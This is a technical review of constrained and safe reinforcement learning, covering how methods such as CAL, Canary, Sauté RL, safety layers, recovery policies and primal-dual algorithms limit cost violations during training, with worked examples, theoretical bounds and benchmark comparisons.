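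Noise often shrinks as a policy improves, but many algorithms include an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness and keeps the noise from shrinking. *Handling Cost and Constraints with Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Markowitz, Silverberg and Collins, 2023) uses such a bonus to steer the policy towards a chosen level of randomness. If the bonus holds the robot's noise at 0.1, the robot has to aim for 0.8 instead of 0.9 to bring its cost down to 23.

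Some algorithms also periodically reset the agent's networks while keeping the stored episodes. This often improves learning, but Markowitz and colleagues warn that it may be unsuitable where cumulative cost matters. A reset policy can repeat mistakes that the old one had learned to avoid.

### Hazards the agent rarely meets

Suppose a policy runs into a hazard in one episode out of 200 and otherwise incurs no cost. A batch of 20 episodes misses the hazard with probability (199/200)²⁰, or about 90%. The policy needs about 600 episodes, or 30 batches, to have a 95% chance of running into it at least once.

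If the hazard costs 1,000, the policy's cost return is 5, which violates a limit of 2, but nine batches out of ten contain no cost. A multiplier with a learning rate of 0.01 falls by 0.02 after each of those batches, unless it is already at zero, and rises by 0.48 after a batch that contains the hazard.

Exploration also takes the agent into states that its cost critic has not been trained on. The critic's predictions there are based on similar states, so if those were all safe, it will predict a cost close to zero. Even after the agent meets a hazard, the critic may be slow to predict cost in the states leading up to it. Critics learn partly from their own predictions, so each encounter may extend the predicted cost back by only one step. A robot that has to brake ten steps before a hazard would then need to hit it about ten times. Training repeatedly on stored episodes reduces that number,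 but the agent still has to meet the hazard at least once.

### A cautious cost critic

One remedy is to assume that unfamiliar actions are more costly than they look. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do this in an algorithm called CAL. It trains several cost critics on the same data from different starting weights and uses the estimate

average prediction + k × standard deviation of the predictions.

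Suppose the cost estimate for an action is the mean of three critics' predictions plus k standard deviations, with k set to 1. If the critics predict 9, 10 and 11 for one action, the estimate is 10.8. If they predict 4, 10 and 16 for a second action, as they might in an unfamiliar situation, the estimate is 14.9. The higher estimate pushes the policy away from the second action until the critics' predictions for it are closer together.

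CAL learns from stored episodes, so its critics are prone to the underestimation described earlier. Wu and colleagues argue that such errors matter more for cost than for reward. A reward critic only has to rank actions correctly, but the multiplier depends on comparing cost with a fixed limit, so a small error can move the multiplier in the wrong direction.

The safety margin rules out some policies that are actually safe. To shrink it, CAL adds the quadratic penalty of an augmented Lagrangian, which makes the policy fluctuate less. The agent then collects most of its data in a smaller region, where the critics' estimates come to agree, and the margin shrinks. Wu and colleagues call adding this penalty local convexification, because a strong enough penalty gives the objective a single well-defined optimum near a solution.

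In their experiments with six seeds, both parts were necessary. Setting k to zero led to many more violations, and in two tasks where robots press buttons, the final policy still exceeded the limit. Without the quadratic penalty, cost and reward oscillated severely. Too strong a penalty slowed the improvement in reward.

They also tested CAL on a real advertising platform, where a bidding policy must meet a target return for each of 47,244 advertisers. The policy could change only once a week. CAL gave no protection in the first week, when it and the four methods it was compared with all missed between 30% and 32% of the targets. By the fourth week it had a modest advantage, missing 17.3% while the others missed between 19.5% and 23.1%. It also brought in more than twice as much in payments as any of them.

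CAL needs no model of the environment and no safe policy to start from. Its weakness is that if none of its critics has data on a hazard, they may all predict a cost near zero, which leaves no safety margin around that hazard. CAL's estimate is supposed to exceed the true cost, but it did not do so early in training on one of the button tasks, where costs were sparse.

### Limiting the share of bad episodes

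*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) constrains the probability that an episode's cost C exceeds d to be at most a small value ε, instead of constraining the average cost. Its algorithm, Canary, extends CPO.

The obvious approach is to count the episodes that exceed the limit, but this gives little information when they are rare. With a true rate of 2%, two out of three batches of 20 episodes contain none. Canary instead uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the cost, which depend on every episode. Cantelli's inequality states that, if μ is below d,

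P(C ≥ d) ≤ σ²/(σ² + (d − μ)²).

The right-hand side is at most ε when d − μ ≥ σ√(1/ε − 1). For ε = 0.02, the square root is 7, so the average cost must be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. With a limit of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, the average cost can be at most 30.

About two standard deviations would be enough if costs followed a normal distribution, but they can be far from normal. Under that assumption, about one episode in a billion would have exceeded the limit in one of Tangri and Calliess's tasks, and about one in ten million in another. The actual rates were 0.2% and 1.1%, respectively.

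They tested Canary with ε = 0.02 and 30 seeds on three tasks: an ant with a limited battery, a robot that reaches goals among hazards, and a walk across a small icy grid. The table gives the share of episodes over the limit, then the reward, both averaged over the second half of training. Here CPO constrains the number of episodes over the limit, while CPPO and CVaR-CPO limit the average cost of the worst 2% of episodes.

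| Method | Ant, limit 150 | Goals, limit 100 | Icy grid, limit 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 69.4% / 1,321 | 51.2% / 69.0 | 30.8% / 1.00 |
| CPO | 3.0% / 203 | 6.0% / 12.1 | 4.1% / 0.96 |
| CPPO | 4.8% / 48 | 4.5% / 7.3 | 35.4% / 1.00 |
| CVaR-CPO | 3.8% / 123 | 1.5% / 6.4 | 2.0% / 0.93 |
| Canary | 0.2% / 81 | 1.1% / 4.0 | 1.6% / 0.67 |

Canary had the fewest episodes over the limit in every task, but it earned about a third less reward than CVaR-CPO in each. In the ant and goal tasks it never satisfied its condition, because the average cost typically settled only five or six standard deviations below the limit. Its violation rates there were still low because the condition was very strict and Canary came close to meeting it.

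These averages leave out the first half of training, when exploration causes most violations. A separate test on the icy grid, with a limit of 15, gives some idea of this early period. At first, about 35% of episodes exceeded the limit. The rate took about 20,000 steps to fall from 30% to 10% regardless of ε, so a stricter target didn't bring it down any sooner.

Canary doesn't need a model either, but it needs costs to occur often. In the example where the agent meets a hazard once in 200 episodes, the measured mean and standard deviation are both zero in 90% of batches, so Canary would reveal no more danger than a simple count would.

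### Showing the agent its remaining budget

To estimate the variance, Canary has to split the square of an episode's cost into contributions from individual steps. If the cost so far is y, a step with cost c adds c² + 2yc to the square. A step with a cost of 1 adds 1 at the start of an episode, but 21 once the cost has reached 10. Since the contribution depends on y, Canary includes y in the state.

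*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022), which Tangri and Calliess cite as a precedent, uses this kind of addition to apply the limit to every episode. It adds the remaining cost budget to the state and replaces the reward with a penalty once the agent has used up the budget. If the budget is 25 and a shortcut through a hazard costs 5, an agent with 20 left can take the shortcut, while an agent with 3 left should go around. An ordinary policy can't distinguish these cases because its state doesn't include the remaining budget.

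The approach requires a reliable measurement of cost at every step, including after training. If a sensor misses a collision, the agent acts on a remaining budget that is too high. Information about the budget also doesn't prevent violations early in training, because the agent learns what happens when the budget runs out by exceeding it.

### Correcting an action before the agent takes it

The remedies described so far change what the agent learns, whereas Dalal and colleagues add a safety layer that checks each action and changes it if necessary. The layer can therefore prevent violations even when the policy is still random.

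The layer works with measurable quantities such as a temperature or the distance to a wall. Let q be the current value, q_max its limit, and a the action that the policy proposes. A neural network trained beforehand predicts how strongly each part of the action will affect q, which gives the linear model

next q ≈ q + gᵀa,

where the vector g depends on the state. The layer then makes the smallest change to the action that keeps the predicted value within the limit:

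a_safe = a − max(0, (q + gᵀa − q_max)/(gᵀg)) · g.

Suppose a machine is at 78 degrees with a limit of 80, g is (1, 0.5), and the policy proposes the action (3, 1). The predicted temperature is 81.5. The layer changes the action to (1.8, 0.4), which brings the prediction down to 80. If the first part of the action raised the temperature by 1.5 degrees per unit instead of 1, the temperature would reach 80.9 degrees, above the limit.

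Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on simulated tasks in which an object had to stay inside a bounded region. They report no violations during reinforcement learning and faster learning than without the layer. However, they first trained the model on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. Each episode ended at a time limit or at the first violation, so up to 1,000 violations per task could have occurred before the count began. If a company already has records from an existing system, the model can learn from those instead.

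The layer also checks only one step ahead. A vehicle moving at 2 metres per second that can brake at 4 metres per second squared needs half a metre to stop, but it covers only 0.2 metres in a time step of 0.1 seconds. If the layer intervened only when the next step would hit the wall, the vehicle could not stop in time. Dalal and colleagues therefore set the limit a little before the true boundary. They also assume that at most one constraint requires a correction at a time, which worked in their tasks even near corners but may not work in a system with many interacting limits.

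### Handing control to a backup

A system can also switch to a different policy instead of adjusting an action. *Recovery RL* (2020) trains one policy to earn reward and a second to bring the agent back to safety. Before training begins, it uses existing data to learn where violations are likely. The recovery policy then takes over when the agent gets close to a violation.

*Recovery RL* reports a trade-off between successes and violations 2 to 20 times better than that of earlier methods in six simulated settings, and 3 times better on a physical robot that avoided obstacles using camera images. These relative figures don't show how many violations remained. The method also needs existing data that includes violations or near misses, which some earlier system had to cause. If a hazard is missing from the data, the recovery policy may not take over in time.

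In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) use a standard stabilising controller, calculated in advance, as a backup. Their agents keep a system balanced and choose how long to hold each action, because less frequent adjustments save communication. A linear model predicts whether the tilt will exceed a threshold by the next adjustment. If so, a run-time override replaces the agent's action with the backup controller's.

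They compared this with an agent that had only a learned multiplier, which penalised the same predicted events but never blocked an action. The table shows the share of time steps in which the multiplier-only agent exceeded the threshold, and how often the other agent needed the override. Each cell gives the result for the best policy saved during training, then for the final policy.

| Task | Multiplier only: steps over the threshold | With override: actions replaced |
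|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 8.0% / 43.5% | 0.4% / 0.5% |
| Pole on a cart | 0.0% / 0.3% | 0.04% / 11.6% |
| Drone in two dimensions | 35.4% / 59.4% | 2.0% / 12.2% |

These figures come from 100 evaluation episodes for each of three seeds, so they don't measure violations during training. They show that a soft penalty can leave frequent violations even after training. The override also helped the agent learn, because the agent could try longer intervals without losing control. The best policies trained with the override held their actions 1.3 to 2.1 times as long as those trained with a multiplier.

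Haroon and colleagues list zero violations for the agent with the override because they say the override rules them out. However, their proof shows only that the backup reduces the system's overall deviation in the linear model. The tilt can still grow briefly while other deviations shrink.

The result also depends on the task and the learning algorithm. On a drone moving in three dimensions, which required a different algorithm, the agent with only a multiplier also had no violations. The drone's backup was unstable at the chosen time step, and repeated use could have made a deviation grow by about 19% per adjustment. This did no harm in the tests because the trained policy never triggered the override.

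This kind of override needs prior knowledge: a known balance point, a linear model that is accurate near it, and a working backup controller. Moderate model errors can be tolerable. When the masses in the cart task were 30% lower than in the model, the override acted on 13.9% of steps and the system remained stable. But finding a backup controller is much harder for a robot navigating a cluttered room, where no single balance point exists.

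### Practising in a learned model

An agent can also do much of its exploration in a learned simulator, where mistakes do no damage. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* trains teams of agents this way. Its method, CA-MAMBA, uses real episodes to train a network that predicts future states, rewards and costs, then improves the policies on short episodes simulated by the network.

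Using a model greatly reduces the amount of real experience required. In StarCraft battles, where the cost is the number of units lost, CA-MAMBA had a lower cost after 100,000 real steps than two model-free methods in 23 of 24 settings. The stronger of the two typically needed 10 to 20 times as many steps to match CA-MAMBA's cost and win rate.

Fewer steps did not mean safer steps. In a task where two agents jointly control a simulated ant under a speed limit, with a cost limit of 25, the average cost over three runs changed as follows:

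| Real steps | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 836 | 0 |
| 500,000 | 1,086 | 7 |
| 700,000 | 1,614 | 53 |
| 800,000 | 1,794 | 83 |
| 900,000 | 1,838 | 33 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,836 | 17 |

This is the familiar overshoot that occurs when an agent learns to run before its multiplier has time to rise. The excess over the limit totaled about 14,500 across about 1,000 episodes, an average of 14.5 per episode, or 58% of the limit. MACPO, a multi-agent version of CPO, had almost no excess in the same number of steps.

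MACPO had barely learned to move after a million steps, with a reward of only 268, which makes its record less impressive. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* also points out that CA-MAMBA reached a better policy with a total cost of about 23,000, compared with 93,000 for MACPO over ten million steps. But MACPO's total averages about 9 per episode, well under the limit, so the constraint allowed much of that cost. Comparing the totals therefore doesn't show that CA-MAMBA caused fewer violations in reaching a given level of skill.

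A learned model needs no prior knowledge of the environment, but it can underestimate cost and make an unsafe policy look safe. CA-MAMBA's model underestimated cost in 17 of the 18 runs that could be checked, and by about a third in two tasks. If the multiplier relied on predicted cost, an error of that size would let the real cost settle at about 38 when the limit is 25. CA-MAMBA therefore updates its multiplier from real episodes. In one StarCraft battle with a limit of zero, the team lost an average of 2.05 units with this method and 2.49 when the multiplier used predicted cost, but with three runs each, the difference could be due to chance.

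## What can be proved about violations during learning?

A theorem covers every task that meets its assumptions, not only those tested in experiments. But the older guarantees for primal-dual methods apply to the average cost over all the policies in a training run, which can be within the limit even when half of the policies exceed it.

### Averages and last iterates

*ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) points out that standard primal-dual methods guarantee only average-iterate convergence, in which the average of all the policies and multipliers so far approaches the solution. They don't guarantee last-iterate convergence, in which the newest policy and multiplier approach it.

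The "average" policy is usually a mixture policy, which picks one past iterate at random before each episode. In the earlier run that alternated between costs of 15 and 35, the mixture has an expected cost of 25, which meets the limit of 25, so the alternation could continue forever without contradicting the theorem.

Few engineers would use the mixture anyway. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that it requires storing every iterate, and that any single policy drawn from it may violate the constraint badly. Averaging the weights of neural networks doesn't work either, according to Moskovitz and colleagues. In practice people keep the last policy, which has no guarantee.

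### Why a small signed sum proves little

Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta brought the distinction between signed violations and cost regret into constrained reinforcement learning in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020). They studied an agent learning an unknown environment over K episodes and called the weakness of the signed sum "error cancellations".

Over 10,000 episodes, a run that alternates like this has a signed sum of no more than 10 but a cost regret of 50,000. It would satisfy a theorem that bounds the signed sum by √K, which is 100 here, but not one that bounds cost regret by √K. The cost regret bound would also allow at most 10 episodes with a violation of 10 or more, since each adds at least 10 to the total.

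Efroni and colleagues proved bounds of both kinds, for different algorithms. Two of the algorithms use linear programming, which works because the cost return is a linear function of how often the policy takes each action in each state. A solver can therefore find the best policy within the limit directly, without a multiplier that could lag. The agent still violates the limit while its knowledge is poor, because these algorithms lower the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions so that the agent tries them. The reduction shrinks like 1/√n after n visits, and summing these reductions gives a cost regret that grows like √K.

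Efroni and colleagues could bound only the signed sum for their two Lagrangian algorithms. They suspected this was a real difference rather than a gap in the proof, and left open whether a stronger guarantee was possible. Signed bounds are still common. For example, *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) proves one for an algorithm that learns its own description of the states.

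### Turning the circle into a spiral

The toy oscillator from earlier shows what a last-iterate guarantee has to overcome. Let x be the cost minus the limit, and let y be the multiplier minus its resting value of 1. The policy update then lowers the product xy and the multiplier update raises it:

x ← x − ηy and y ← y + ηx,

where η is the step size. Moskovitz and colleagues use the same two-variable problem. The solution is x = y = 0, but each step moves at a right angle to the direction of the solution. Infinitely small steps would trace a circle. Finite steps multiply the distance from the solution by √(1 + η²) each time, so the path spirals outward. (This ignores the rule that λ can't fall below zero.)

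Regularisation adds a term that pulls each variable back. Using λ = y + 1, the updates become

x ← x − η(y + τx) and y ← y + η(x − τλ),

where τ sets the strength of the pull. In a real algorithm, an entropy bonus takes the place of the τx term. The multiplier's term makes its running total leak, so that λ loses a share ητ of its value at every update.

The optimistic method adds no such term. It predicts the next gradient by assuming that the latest change will repeat, which means doubling the current gradient and subtracting the previous one:

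x ← x − η(2y − y_prev) and y ← y + η(2x − x_prev).

The table shows each method's distance from the point where it would come to rest, as a multiple of its starting distance, with η = 0.3 and τ = 1/3.

| Steps | Plain | Regularised | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| 20 | 2.37 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| 40 | 5.60 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

However, the regularised method converges to a point with λ = 0.9 and a cost 0.3 above the limit, because the leak keeps the multiplier slightly too low. Reducing τ to 0.1 cuts the excess to 0.1, but the pull is then too weak for a step size of 0.3 and the path spirals outward again, so the step size must also fall below 0.2. Higher accuracy therefore requires a weaker pull and smaller steps, which slow convergence.

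The optimistic method has no such bias. It adds the latest change in x to every multiplier update, which is the same as adding a proportional term to the running total, with K_P equal to the multiplier's learning rate.

Moskovitz and colleagues proved that making only the multiplier optimistic, while leaving the policy's algorithm unchanged, isn't enough in general. In their two-variable example, the path kept cycling. This doesn't contradict the earlier result that a proportional term on the multiplier alone can damp the toy oscillator, because that term's gain was 0.2 with a learning rate of 0.01, twenty times the gain the optimistic rule would supply.

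### Rates for the last iterate

*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) turned both ideas into algorithms that update the policy and the multiplier together, with the same step size. Both proofs assume that some policy has an expected cost strictly below the limit, and that the algorithm has access to the exact expected reward and cost of each policy it tries.

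After about 1/ε⁶ updates, their regularised method brings the reward to within ε of the best allowed value and reduces any violation to below ε. The exponent reflects the compromise in the toy problem. The proof sets τ in proportion to ε² and η in proportion to ε⁴, and each update shrinks the remaining error by a fraction of about ητ, which is proportional to ε⁶. For ε = 0.1, this means about a million updates, before constants and logarithmic factors.

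In theory, the optimistic method is much faster. Its distance from the solution shrinks by a constant factor at every update, so the number of updates it needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. But the proof also assumes that every state can be a starting state and that all optimal policies visit any given state equally often. The constant factor depends on the problem, and Lu and colleagues warn that the constants behind it could be unbounded.

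In a small experiment by Ding and colleagues, a plain primal-dual method oscillated and was violating the constraint at the end. The regularised method oscillated only early on, and the optimistic method barely oscillated. PID control was just as smooth but earned far less reward. This is weak evidence against a well-tuned PID controller, because all four methods used a step size of 0.1.

Lu and colleagues reduced the requirement to about 1/ε^3.5 updates for a regularised method, or roughly 3,000 for ε = 0.1, again ignoring constants. They also removed the assumption about starting states. Taking more policy steps between multiplier updates lowers the exponent further, towards 2. Their theorem covers a policy that the algorithm trains at the end, with the final multiplier held fixed, and doesn't bound the costs of earlier policies.

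Like any convergence theorem, a last-iterate guarantee allows early iterates to violate the cost limit. Controlling those early violations requires a bound on cost regret.

### Cost regret in an unknown environment

*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) answered the question that Efroni and colleagues had left open. Its regularised primal-dual method learns an unknown environment with any number of constraints, and the cost regret over K episodes grows no faster than K^0.93. The share of episodes that exceed the limit by any fixed amount therefore approaches zero as training continues.

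The average violation per episode may fall extremely slowly. Its bound shrinks like K^−0.07, where K is the number of episodes, so halving the bound takes about 20,000 times as many episodes. If the bound on total violation grew like √K, it would take four times as many. Müller and colleagues think a tighter analysis may be possible. Their method did better in simulation than the theorem implies, but with settings they chose by hand. With the settings from the theorem, it needed very many episodes to show any benefit.

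The simulations used random environments with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, in which reward and safety conflicted. The plain method kept oscillating around the limit, while the regularised method's oscillations died down. The plain method looked better when measured by the signed sum. Raising the learning rate made its oscillations faster but not smaller. In the earlier toy model, a faster multiplier did shrink the oscillations, but the policy's speed stayed fixed, whereas one learning rate controls both in these simulations.

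### A safety margin that shrinks

*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) adds a safety margin to regularisation. Its algorithm, FlexDOME, sets a target below the true limit, by a margin that starts large and shrinks as the agent learns.

Other methods also tighten the limit. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) does so in every episode when it requires strict compliance. Controlling cost regret this way is difficult because the margin has to cover the error in each episode separately. Suppose the algorithm sets its target 2 below the limit in each of four episodes and overshoots that target by 4, 0, 4 and 0. The margins and the errors both add up to 8, so the signed sum of violations is zero. But the cost exceeds the limit by 2 in two of the episodes, so cost regret is 4.

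Zuo and colleagues proved that the violation in episode t is at most

[ eₜ − mₜ ]₊,

where mₜ is the margin and eₜ combines the error from learning with the bias from regularisation. With their step sizes, eₜ shrinks roughly like t^(−1/6). They chose a margin that shrinks at the same rate but is large enough to cover it, so the bound on the violation eventually falls to zero. Total cost regret over T episodes then stays nearly constant, growing at most like a power of log T.

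The margin reduces reward in every episode, and reduces it more when the safest policy is close to the limit. The sum of t^(−1/6) over T episodes is about 1.2·T^(5/6), so the bound on lost reward (the total shortfall from the best allowed policy) grows as T^(5/6). The next table compares the guarantees, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Method | What the violation bound covers | Violation bound | Lost reward |
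|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues, linear programming | Cost regret | √K | √K |
| Efroni and colleagues, Lagrangian | Signed sum only | √K | √K, signed |
| Müller and colleagues | Cost regret | K^0.93 | K^0.93 |
| Zuo and colleagues | Cost regret | Nearly constant | K^(5/6) |

At a million episodes, √K is 1,000, K^(5/6) is 100,000 and K^0.93 is about 380,000.

A "nearly constant" bound can still be large. The proof allows for the worst possible violation in every episode of an initial period, when the margin may be too large for any policy to satisfy. The length of this period grows with the ninth power of the number of steps per episode, H. For H = 5, that factor alone is about 2 million.

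Zuo and colleagues tested FlexDOME in random environments with 20 states, five actions and five steps, using five seeds. Its violations stayed close to zero, while those of a plain primal-dual method and an earlier regularised one oscillated. FlexDOME also oscillated severely when they removed its regularisation. They multiplied the theoretical margin by 0.00001 because it was too cautious, so the experiment supports the design in general but doesn't test the margin that the theorem relies on.

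### When zero violation is possible

An agent that knows nothing about its environment can't guarantee zero violation. Suppose it has two buttons, one of which costs 0 and the other 100, and the limit is 25. It presses the left button with probability p. If the left button is the one that costs 100, the cost return is 100p, and otherwise it is 100(1 − p). At least one of these is 50 or more, so every first policy violates the limit by at least 25 in one of the two cases. Müller and colleagues note that the same holds for any unknown environment without further assumptions.

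A known safe policy changes this, provided that it leaves some slack. Suppose the safe policy has a cost return of 15, the limit is 25, and no episode can cost more than 1,000. The agent can run an untested policy in a randomly chosen share p of episodes as long as

(1 − p)·15 + p·1,000 ≤ 25,

which allows p to be about 1%. The combined policy keeps its cost return within the limit even if the untested policy is as bad as possible. If the data later show that the untested policy costs at most 100, the share can rise to about 12%. With a safe policy exactly at the limit, p would have to be zero and the agent could never explore this way.

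This argument works only for a limit on average cost, since a single exploratory episode could still cost 1,000. It also assumes a reliable estimate of the safe policy's cost. Efroni and colleagues describe earlier methods that build up a budget in much the same way, by running a trusted policy before exploring, but judge them too conservative to perform well in practice.

Most of these theorems assume slack, which is a weaker requirement. FlexDOME and the method of Müller and colleagues require that a policy with cost strictly below the limit exists, but not that it is known. This is enough to bound the total violation, but not to prevent the first violation.

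Other methods that guarantee zero violation need different knowledge. C-TRPO's idealised version must start from a safe policy and use exact gradients. *Safety in the Face of Adversity* (Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy, 2025) guarantees zero violation in every round of online convex optimisation, where a learner repeatedly makes a choice and then incurs a loss. The constraints can change, but only slightly between rounds. This result doesn't apply directly to reinforcement learning, where the return is generally not a concave function of the policy.

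The phrase "zero violation" can also refer to a much weaker guarantee. Ding and colleagues obtain zero violation for the last policy by tightening the limit slightly, but their guarantee does not cover the policies before it. In other papers, the phrase means only that the signed sum of violations is zero.

### How far this is from neural networks

Most of these proofs assume a finite number of states and actions, and the methods for unknown environments count how often the agent has tried each action in each state. A robot with ten sensors, each rounded to ten levels, has ten billion states. It will never visit most of them, so the counts can't provide useful estimates for those states.

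Long episodes can make the bound on cost regret uninformative even when there are few states. For linear programming, the bound grows like H²·√(S·N·K), where H is the number of steps per episode, K is the number of episodes, S is the number of states and N is the largest number of states that can follow any one action. If each step costs at most 1, no algorithm's cost regret can exceed H·K. With 1,000 steps per episode, 100 states and 10 possible next states, the bound becomes smaller than H·K only after about a billion episodes, while the Safety Gym runs described earlier lasted about 10,000.

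Some results replace the table of states with a fixed set of features, numbers that describe each state and action, and the estimates must then be extremely accurate. Ding and colleagues require an error proportional to ε⁸, and Lu and colleagues relax this to ε⁴. For ε = 0.1, these powers are 0.00000001 and 0.0001. *Towards Achieving Optimal Strong Regret and Constraint Violation* also uses fixed features. Its algorithm, APMPO, doesn't build a full model of the environment. The paper proves nearly the best possible growth rate for cost regret when some policy keeps its cost strictly below the limit, and a slower but still sublinear rate without that assumption. Unlike the features in these results, a neural network's features change during training.

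The theory also treats uncertainty in the opposite way to the cautious cost critics described earlier. An optimistic algorithm assigns an unfamiliar action a lower cost than the one estimated from data, and the proof relies on each visit correcting the estimate. A neural network has no reliable equivalent of a visit count. If its optimism persists near a hazard, the agent could keep returning there.

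Experiments with neural networks are encouraging but few. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated walker to move while keeping its height below a limit. With an ordinary method, individual runs alternated between walking normally and lying on the ground, even though the average over seeds looked stable. Their optimistic method, ReLOAD, improved on strong baselines in several difficult control tasks. Its convergence proof doesn't fully explain this success because, as Müller and colleagues point out, the proof covers a hypothetical version that can't be run efficiently.

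*Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) tested a method with bounds on cost regret in simulations of a quadrotor and a building, running each ten times. After the early part of training, the penalty weights of competing methods varied about three times as widely as those of the tested method. Their policies crossed the budget about four times as often on the quadrotor and nine times as often in the building. But choosing between controllers is a much smaller problem than training one. Lu and colleagues tested their method only on small problems and left large-scale control to future work.

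## Which methods violate least in direct comparisons?

The theorems cover few of the methods people use to train neural networks, so choosing among those methods requires experiments. The most useful experiments run many algorithms on the same tasks and record violations during training, but their rankings differ. P3O, the fixed-penalty method, had the lowest cost regret in most tasks of one comparison and the highest in most tasks of a more independent one.

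### Ten algorithms on eight tasks

Milosevic and colleagues trained C-TRPO and nine other algorithms for 10 million steps on four tasks with speed limits and four navigation tasks, using five seeds. One of the nine is CUP, which improves reward first and then projects the policy back towards the limit. The next table averages their results within each group. It shows reward in the speed tasks as a share of the highest reward any of the ten methods earned. Rewards in the navigation tasks were often close to zero, so the table includes them only for the simple robot's goal task and the racing car's circle task.

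| Method | Cost regret, speed | Reward, speed | Cost regret, navigation | Reward, goals | Reward, circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 63 | 97% | 3,887 | 5.7 | 0.9 |
| C-TRPO | 398 | 95% | 3,213 | 20.9 | 30.3 |
| PCPO | 453 | 62% | 3,973 | 18.8 | 6.9 |
| CPO | 1,538 | 96% | 3,387 | 20.4 | 29.8 |
| PPO with PID | 2,019 | 99% | 2,511 | 6.1 | 8.1 |
| IPO | 2,109 | 94% | 4,614 | 6.6 | 1.5 |
| FOCOPS | 2,563 | 95% | 6,498 | 17.6 | 24.7 |
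| PPO, plain multiplier | 3,079 | 78% | 9,369 | 9.4 | 30.9 |
| TRPO, plain multiplier | 3,127 | 80% | 5,539 | 18.5 | 34.6 |
| CUP | 3,310 | 96% | 10,857 | 22.4 | 27.6 |

P3O had the lowest cost regret in six of the eight tasks. Its navigation average is high only because of the car's button task, where its regret was 12,134. Milosevic and colleagues say that P3O gives up reward to keep its regret low, but their figures show this only in navigation. In the speed tasks, it earned as much reward as CPO with a small fraction of the regret. In the circle task, P3O's reward of 0.9 suggests that it hardly learned the task, while C-TRPO earned 30.3 with only slightly more regret (1,466 against 1,368).

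In the speed tasks, C-TRPO had similar regret to PCPO and earned about 50% more reward. It had far lower regret than CPO in three of the speed tasks, but in the navigation tasks the two had nearly the same regret except in the circle task. C-TRPO also finished above a cost of 25 in three of the four navigation tasks, with costs of 27, 30 and 37. These higher costs don't show in the average over all tasks, where C-TRPO looks safe at the end of training.

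TRPO with a plain Lagrange multiplier finished with a cost at or below 25 in seven of the eight tasks, but its regret in the speed tasks was almost eight times C-TRPO's.

Perhaps the clearest result in the comparison is that PPO with PID control had lower cost regret than PPO with a plain multiplier in all eight tasks. It was also the only method that kept regret below 6,000 in the button task. However, it earned much less reward than the plain multiplier in the circle task and somewhat less in the goal task.

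### ADRC against other families

Zhang and colleagues also compared ADRC with CUP, IPO and two older multiplier methods, RCPO and PDO. They used three seeds and two speed-limit tasks, one with a two-legged "half-cheetah" and one with a one-legged hopper. Each cell gives the share of training episodes over the limit, the average excess and the average reward during training.

| Method | Half-cheetah | Hopper |
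|---|---|---|
| PDO | 32.0% / 9.7 / 1,691 | 27.6% / 8.4 / 1,098 |
| CUP | 22.6% / 4.5 / 1,532 | 37.1% / 5.5 / 1,085 |
| RCPO | 18.3% / 4.8 / 1,498 | 37.6% / 5.5 / 1,248 |
| IPO | 29.2% / 0.8 / 1,461 | 52.0% / 1.7 / 1,083 |
| RCPO with ADRC | 0% / 0 / 1,330 | 2.6% / 0.1 / 1,187 |
| TRPO with ADRC | 1.2% / 0.1 / 1,743 | 7.8% / 0.3 / 1,168 |
| PPO with ADRC | 8.5% / 0.6 / 1,504 | 11.0% / 0.9 / 1,084 |

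The paper defines the excess as an average over violating episodes only, but its numbers fit an average over all episodes, which would make the excess a cost regret per episode. In one of its other experiments, 87.3% of episodes exceeded the limit of 25, the excess was 37.4 and the average cost was 61.5. If the excess covered only violating episodes, the average cost could be at most 25 + 0.873 × 37.4, or about 57.7.

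IPO does much better when judged by the size of its violations than by their frequency. It broke the limit in half of the hopper's episodes, but only slightly, as expected of a barrier that holds cost close to the limit.

The fairest test of ADRC here compares RCPO with and without it, because only the multiplier rule changes. With ADRC, violations nearly disappeared, and average reward during training fell by 11% in one task and 5% in the other. The final policies' reward fell more, by 28% and 20%. However, RCPO's final hopper policy without ADRC had a cost of 37.5, so part of its reward came from breaking the limit.

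During training, PDO had the largest excess of any method in both tasks, but its final half-cheetah policy had the lowest cost (5.8) and the highest reward of all seven methods.

The comparison doesn't include P3O, CPO, PCPO or C-TRPO, the methods with the lowest regret in the speed tasks of the larger benchmark. It supports ADRC as a better multiplier rule, but it doesn't show whether ADRC violates less than those four.

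### Other comparisons

OmniSafe's case study covers four tasks with five seeds and 10 million steps. It gives plots and a short description, but no exact numbers. CPO and PPO with a plain multiplier earned the most reward and had the largest cost swings, with PPO's larger than CPO's. P3O and PCPO had smaller cost swings and earned less reward. In a second group, PID control greatly reduced the worst violations, CUP kept most episodes below the limit, and Sauté RL did well at both. The plots leave out outliers, so the claims about the worst violations are the weakest.

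Tomilin and colleagues found nearly the opposite for P3O. Over ten seeds, P3O had the highest cumulative violation in seven of CRAX's eight basic tasks. The results differ most for the humanoid with a speed limit, where P3O's average excess was larger than the limit itself in CRAX but its cost regret was zero in the C-TRPO benchmark.

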